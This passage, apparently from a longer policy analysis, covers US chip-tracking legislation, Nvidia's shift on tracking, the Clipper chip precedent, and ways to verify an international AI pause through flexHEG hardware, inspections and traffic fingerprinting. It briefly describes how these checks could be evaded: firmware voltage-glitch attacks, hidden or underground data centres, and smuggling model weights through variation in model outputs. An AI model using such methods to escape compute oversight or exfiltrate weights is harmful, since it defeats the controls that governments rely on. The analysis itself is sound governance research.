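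Gulf buyers have shown that they will accept strict conditions for a large enough supply of chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Neither company turned the chips down over the conditions. In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a more favoured group of countries, citing the country's defence partnership and its support for American security interests. The upgrade is therefore not evidence that better monitoring earned easier access.

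European governments have objected to American limits on how many chips they could buy. When the Biden administration capped sales to some EU members in January 2025, the European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration dropped the caps that May. A dispute over email suggests how Europeans might react to an off-switch on chips. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off its services to the court. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

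That is a clear case of a buyer leaving an American supplier because it feared losing service. But office software is much easier to replace than an AI chip, and the court was reacting to a loss of service that its staff believed had already happened.

### What a boycott would cost a pause

The damage from a boycott depends mainly on whether the requirement also covers chips inside the United States. Suppose, as before, that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power, China has 9% and everyone else has 16%. Suppose too that every new American chip sold outside China has the feature, enough time has passed for old chips to disappear, and some buyers elsewhere have moved to chips without it. Covered compute would then be:

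| Share of computing power elsewhere that moves to other chips | Requirement on exported chips only | Requirement that also covers chips in the US |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 91% |
| A quarter | 12% | 87% |
| Half | 8% | 83% |
| All | 0% | 75% |

A boycott could leave an export-only law with no chips to cover, but such a law could not produce a 90% cut even without a boycott. If the law also included chips in the United States, a total boycott would still leave three quarters of the world's computing power covered. But the 90% target would be missed if more than about one sixteenth of the computing power outside the United States and China moved to chips the law doesn't cover.

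A shortage of Chinese chips will limit how many buyers switch away from American ones for some years. A law on American chips would apply to AMD as well as Nvidia, so a buyer who refused the compliance feature would have to turn to China, whose chipmakers cannot yet meet demand at home. The CAIS Action Fund concedes that this limit is temporary, because each new restriction gives China and its potential customers another reason to invest in Chinese production.

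Buyers are also likely to react more strongly to operating licences than to tracking. Tracking takes away some of an honest buyer's privacy and adds paperwork, while a licence lets someone else decide whether the whole data centre can run. The Malaysian government's calm reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would receive Foster's 2027 bill.

### Nvidia's change of position

In May 2025, as lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By the end of July, Nvidia faced pressure both from some Americans who wanted off-switches in exported chips and from the Chinese regulator, which suspected that the company had already installed them.

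Nvidia answered both in August, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. It argued that no secret backdoor could be good, because hackers would find it too. But it also said that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", a distinction the CAIS Action Fund later quoted against it. That distinction left room for a tracking program that customers chose to install, and Nvidia had built one by December.

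The company kept resisting a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking provisions untested and potentially infeasible. Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked globally before any law required it, and pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks). The CAIS Action Fund replied that nobody could prove the technology at that scale while the industry refused to deploy it. For air-gapped sites, it pointed to the audits and written assurances that the Act also accepts.

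That second reply comes at a price for people who want a pause, because chips covered by paperwork need no new feature.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reports that a former congressional aide who had dealt with Nvidia for months called the company the biggest opponent of the bill. Then, in November, a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive changed the politics. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bills, told the same reporters that siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt the White House.

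According to The Standard, on 30 November Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for overseas neoclouds and backed a law to support the new rules on remote access, although it had warned in July that such a law could have "a material impact on our business". Three days later Huang conceded to senators that smuggling was happening, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

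Nvidia conceded less than the headlines suggest. Neither its announcement nor the written testimony endorses the Chip Security Act by name, and the announcement sets no start date. Foreign buyers have reason to ask what they are agreeing to, because the announcement does not specify whether customers must add the software to machines they already own. TechCrunch also reported that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's documentation, where the program on the customer's computer reports to Nvidia's cloud.

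Nvidia has accepted tracking software that the customer installs and can delete, but it has never withdrawn its statement that chips should not have kill switches. A company that expected Congress to act could reasonably choose such software as the least burdensome form of tracking, and then argue that smuggling no longer justifies anything stronger.

### Concessions made to pass the bill

The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act has a clause that releases the Commerce Department from any duty to require kill switches. Supporters' arguments for the bill may outlast that clause. The CAIS Action Fund agrees with Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware. It calls such features vulnerabilities and says the Act "explicitly forbids" them, though the clause only removes a duty to require them.

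Dan Hendrycks, who runs the group's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which suggests that chips might need regular authorisation to keep running. A lobbyist opposing operating licences in 2027 could cite the two documents together. Supporters could answer that a public licence system with several keyholders differs from a secret kill switch. That distinction is fair, but by then supporters would have spent two years telling Congress that tracking had nothing to do with switching chips off.

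This is good evidence for the third premise, but some of the damage would have happened anyway. Nvidia denounced kill switches when almost nobody in Congress had read the Chip Security Act, and it would have fought operating licences whatever came before them. The tracking campaign gave that opposition useful quotations and a clause in a bill. Concessions can also lose their effect quickly, as in November, when a few weeks of bad news undid a year and a half of successful lobbying by Nvidia.

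### The Clipper chip

Critics of tracking often cite the Clipper chip, the phone-encryption chip of 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy into two parts and gave them to two agencies, so that neither could use it alone.
2. At the start of a call, the phones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip then sent a block of data containing that temporary key, locked with the chip's own secret key.
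3. The receiving chip checked the block and refused to work if the check failed.
4. Police who were tapping the line could take their authorisation to both agencies, rebuild the chip's key, unlock the block and decrypt the call.

The flaw that Matt Blaze found in 1994 was in the third step. The check used a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could generate meaningless blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average in Blaze's tests. The call then went through with full encryption, and the block contained nothing useful to the police.

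The scheme was in trouble before anyone knew of the flaw. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, about 80% of Americans opposed it. The government kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't check it properly. The scheme was voluntary, and people who wanted private messages could use PGP, a free encryption program available since 1991. Foreign companies had no reason to buy a phone when two American agencies held its keys.

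The last two causes match the first two premises of the backlash argument. Buyers correctly saw a backdoor in the Clipper chip, and they had alternatives. Buyers of AI chips have much poorer alternatives, because anyone can copy an encryption program but very few companies can make an advanced processor. The Chip Security Act's requirements would also be compulsory for exported chips, and a location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. The Clipper chip is therefore a better warning about operating licences, which give an outsider power over the buyer's machine, than about tracking.

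The government kept trying after the Clipper chip failed. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore said it would consider other designs, including ones without secret methods. The next plans relied on export controls. In 1995 the administration offered to let companies export stronger encryption if approved agents held the keys. In 1996 it allowed exports of 56-bit encryption for two years to companies that promised to add a way to recover keys. IBM and others formed an alliance to develop key-recovery technology.

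Supporters of chip tracking now offer the same bargain of easier exports in return for a feature the government wants. The earlier offer attracted some companies while the controls lasted, but industry kept pressing for exports without conditions, and by January 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls without getting the keys. Export relief stops being an incentive once the controls are lifted. If Washington allowed advanced chips to be sold freely to Malaysia, companies that had accepted tracking to get them would have much less reason to keep it.

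Bills to encourage or require key recovery also failed in Congress in 1997, and a group of cryptographers that included Blaze published a report that year on the risks of such systems. Many of them repeated the warning in 2015, when the FBI wanted a way into encrypted phones. A 2016 draft Senate bill that would have forced companies to unlock data never reached a vote. The Clipper chip's failure gave opponents an example to cite and an organised group of experts, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the later failures, since the technical objections would have been just as strong without it.

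Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act in October 1994, while the Clipper chip was failing. The act required phone companies to build networks that police with legal authority could tap. To get it through, legislators added a clause exempting carriers from decrypting customers' calls unless the carrier had supplied the encryption and held the key.

The law then expanded, much as a tracking law is meant to under the incremental plan. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband providers and many internet phone services, which Congress had not named in 1994. The clause on decryption did not change, and it is still in force more than thirty years after the law passed.

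## Preparing for a pause without export enforcement

People who want a pause could prepare for one directly instead of bargaining over a smuggling bill. Chipmakers could build hardware that rival states would all trust, or governments could let inspectors monitor ordinary chips. Supporting export features for the sake of a pause makes sense only if those features would make a pause enforceable sooner or more reliably than these approaches, or would supply something these approaches need.

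### Chips built for rival states

The most developed proposal for such hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple had the original idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes adding a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and its memory. The enclosure also contains a small second computer, called the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that enters or leaves the chip.

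Suppose a group of states has limited training runs to 10^25 operations, and a French company starts a job on 10,000 of these chips:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own chip performs.
2. The processors exchange encrypted, signed counts and add them up.
3. The job continues while the total is below the limit. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of full speed, they would reach it in about a month.
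4. At 10^25 operations, the processors block the job.
5. If the company finishes earlier, it can publish a signed statement that its model took fewer than 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact number.

A flexHEG could therefore stop frontier training while allowing smaller jobs, which Buterin's weekly permission cannot do. It could not determine how people use the results. If someone uses the chips to look for weaknesses in a computer system, the guarantee processor can't detect whether they plan to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

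The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough approved parties, such as a group of states, had signed them. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggested broadcasting signed updates at regular intervals. In the later design, a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working, so each update would also serve as an operating licence. The states could impose a pause by signing stricter rules or by not signing any updates.

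If the chips' update dates were spread evenly, half the chips would still be following the old rules six weeks after the states decided on a pause. The states could shorten the interval between updates to a week, but only through another update, so they would have to do it at least three months before they needed the shorter interval.

### What the enclosure must withstand

Firmware alone is vulnerable to an attacker with physical access to the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature. An unprotected chip may then accept the forged firmware. The enclosure is meant to keep the attacker's tools away from the chip.

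A tamper-evident enclosure shows permanent damage if someone opens it. That is enough for checking past behaviour, because a state that wants to cheat secretly would not want inspectors to find thousands of broken enclosures. Guarantees about future behaviour need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which erases the chip's keys when opened and can permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. A state that has decided to break the agreement openly will care about losing its chips but not about visible damage.

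Self-destruction also creates a risk for honest owners. If the sensors wrongly destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, an owner with a million $30,000 chips would lose $30 million a year, which is tolerable on equipment worth $30 billion. A faulty batch of sensors could cost far more. To prevent sabotage, the designers would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

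Every state would also have to trust the factory. The designers propose publishing the design, monitoring production and taking sample chips apart. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that this would be enough and, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers put much less effort into advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical impurities in its transistors, which adds no circuits and is almost invisible under an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

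The designers accept that an early system would not be fully trustworthy. They would use it as a temporary measure alongside physical inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage. FlexHEGs would therefore probably supplement inspections at first, and could replace them only after years of testing.

### What exists by late 2026

The designers wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. The 2027 target now looks unachievable, because Ansari's April 2026 review found no working prototype of on-chip metering, which the French example depends on.

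Some of the parts exist. The flexHEG researchers have a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, advertised for engineers to design and prototype them, in a notice posted by jonathan h. Nvidia's chips already offer confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and can attest to the software running. None of these is a chip that blocks computation that would break a shared rule.

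*Technical Options* estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Ansari reports a similar range of 5.5 to 8 years for on-chip metering, but this is only weak confirmation because Onni Aarne worked on both estimates. Ansari also warns that the few companies now making advanced chips may not dominate production for that long.

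Adding the device to existing chips would be quicker. The guarantee processor could replace a server's network card, for example, since data already passes through the card. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Nobody has yet shown that they were right. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends developing offline licensing alongside them.

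### Inspectors and ordinary chips

A pause does not strictly need chips that enforce it. Governments could agree to switch their chips off and let one another's inspectors check. Such an agreement might work like this:

1. Each government declares its AI chips and the buildings that contain them.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records and customs data.
3. Owners move chips from small sites to a few large ones, where inspectors can watch them more easily.
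4. Operators unplug the machines, and inspectors seal the racks and install cameras.
5. Governments look for undeclared sites, using satellites, electricity data and informants.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Inspectors would track chips as well as buildings, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. A government trying to cheat might use several sites with 5,000 chips each instead of one enormous data centre.

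Inspectors could test a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips in a hall are fakes, the chance that a sample of *n* chips contains at least one fake is 1 − 0.99^*n*. A sample of 300 gives about 95%, whether the hall has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only one chip in a thousand is fake, inspectors need a sample of 3,000 for the same confidence. The thousands of replicas that prosecutors describe in the March 2026 smuggling case would have been easy to find this way, provided the inspectors chose the servers themselves and had each sampled chip sign a challenge.

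The inspectorate would still be large. If a pause covered 200 big sites and each needed 20 people to guard it day and night, that would take 4,000 people, 400 times the ten employees that the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to detect violations. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Infrared images can show heat from hidden chips, but a government could put the chips underground and release the heat into a lake. It could also hide their electricity use by building the data centre inside a power plant.

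A government would find it harder to keep the builders, electricians and engineers quiet. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying informants, as the US securities fraud programme does, with 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three informants shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular interviews with staff, since a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors. None of these methods is reliable alone, and they have never been tested together on secret AI data centres.

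### Letting some computing continue

If hospitals may keep using AI, inspectors must also check what the chips are being used for. Ansari notes that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But the users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people disguising their work.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to split chips into groups joined by slow connections, as the hospital's machines could be in the Singapore example. They suggest groups of 128 chips, with outside links that can carry the text of questions and answers but are too slow for training one model across several groups.

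Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a more detailed check. A device on the data centre's outside connections would work as follows:

1. It computes a hash of all the traffic that enters or leaves.
2. It sends the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the traffic itself.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random and ask the owner for the matching data.
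4. Computers in a secure room rerun the declared work and check that it gives the same result.

A glass splitter in the fibre would give the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner could check that no secrets were leaving. In Cankaya's later plan for the secure room, at least three separate computers would do the checking, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. They would release a verdict only if they all agreed. The owner and the inspectors would both need to trust the splitter, but not each other's chips.

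The main leak is in the AI model's own output. The same question can produce slightly different answers on different runs, and a cheat could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a large cluster could leak tens of megabits a second this way. At 20 megabits a second, a cheat could smuggle out a trillion-byte model in less than five days. Cankaya has since shown on a small model that computers can reproduce the original output exactly if the owner records details such as how many requests the chip handled together. If this works on large models, it would close most of the leak.

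Mathematical proofs could eventually replace the secure room, but they are still too slow. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. In one example Cankaya cites, a GPU took more than 13 minutes to prove a single pass through a fairly small language model, a calculation that normally takes less than a second.

Nobody had built the traffic device when Cankaya and colleagues published their design in April 2026. They expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Cankaya's goal is a full system that governments could install within weeks or months of an agreement, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Cankaya's draft leaves open basic questions, such as how to install the equipment securely. The system would also provide no information about data centres that a government had not declared.

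### Comparing the three routes

The figures below keep the earlier assumptions that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power, China has 9%, and the total doubles each year.

| | Export features, then licences | FlexHEG chips | Inspections of ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Licence checks on exported chips from December 2030, if Commerce adds them and takes all the time the Act allows | 3.7 to 7.9 years, or less if engineers can fit the device to existing chips | Almost none for counting and sealing, once governments agree |
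| Covered compute | 16% at most, unless Congress includes American chips | 88% three years after every chipmaker starts fitting the device | 84% if the US and China join, 100% if everyone does |
| A state that cheats secretly | Could probably defeat firmware on today's chips | Would have to defeat the enclosure, which nobody has tested against a state | Would need hidden chips or a way past random checks |
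| A state that cheats openly | Loses its chips when licences expire, unless it can remove the check | Loses its chips if it opens them | Can restart its chips after expelling the inspectors |
| Dependence on one government | High, since Washington sets the rules | Lower, if several states sign the rules and monitor the factories | Low, though each state must admit foreign inspectors |
| If talks fail | Washington keeps the tracking, and perhaps the licences | Owners could keep the hardware under their own rules | Inspectors leave and nothing remains on the chips |

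Inspections have a large advantage in speed and coverage because they apply to existing chips. They require the least new technology but the most political agreement. If only the United States and China took part, the pause would cover 84%, short of Buterin's 90% minimum, so countries with another six percentage points would also have to join.

The main weakness of inspections is that a government can end them. If China expelled the inspectors, it could start reconnecting its chips the same day. Storing parts of the machines in another country would make reconnection take longer, but governments would hesitate to hand over equipment worth billions of dollars. The other side would at least know about the expulsion at once and could restart its own chips.

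That threat might be enough to hold an agreement together. The flexHEG designers use a simple model to work out when a state would rather keep a pause than break it. They suggest that an agreement would be stable if a state that cheated had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning was not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, cheating at these limits is worth roughly 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, so the state gains almost nothing by cheating.

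The result depends heavily on what governments believe. If a government thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% and winning was three times as good as the agreement, cheating would be worth 2.2. FlexHEGs or licences would then matter more, because they could stop the chips of a government that wanted to leave the agreement. A state with its own chip factories could eventually escape this control by making new chips without the device.

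### What the alternatives still need from export enforcement

The flexHEG route depends on export policy more than its international purpose suggests. Its designers expected that demand for better security from AI companies and export rules would pay for the first versions. They hoped the US government would require the hardware in approved foreign data centres, and cited the security conditions in the January 2025 rule, which also capped chip sales. The government has since abandoned that rule and its programme for approved foreign data centres.

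The demand could still come from AI companies, which want to stop rivals from stealing their models. A sealed enclosure with encrypted memory would help. The designers also suggest that governments require such protection on the chips they buy for sensitive work. This would put the hardware in American data centres, which the Chip Security Act doesn't cover, without relying on export enforcement as the justification. But customers who buy the hardware for security want to control their own chips, so they would have little reason to ask for rules signed by foreign governments.

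Inspections would make more direct use of export enforcement. The Commerce Department's planned register of chips could give inspectors a list to check against foreign declarations, and device keys would let them test samples. Nvidia's sales records might be more useful than either, because they also cover chips sold inside the United States. Governments could demand those records through a treaty or an ordinary reporting law, and would not need location checks to do so.

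Export controls also make inspections simpler by concentrating chips in fewer countries, as Scher and Thiergart note. This benefit comes from refusing sales rather than from features on the chips. If better tracking persuades the US government to approve sales to more countries, as the CAIS Action Fund hopes, chips will be more spread out, inspections will be harder, and more governments will have to join a pause.

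Export enforcement could also make China's declarations less accurate. An agreement would require China to list its smuggled chips, and American prosecutors could use the list to trace the smugglers and the companies that supplied them. Chinese owners would so have good reason to hide the chips that inspectors most needed to find. Washington could offer an amnesty for declared chips, but members of Congress who had spent years campaigning against smuggling would find that hard to accept.
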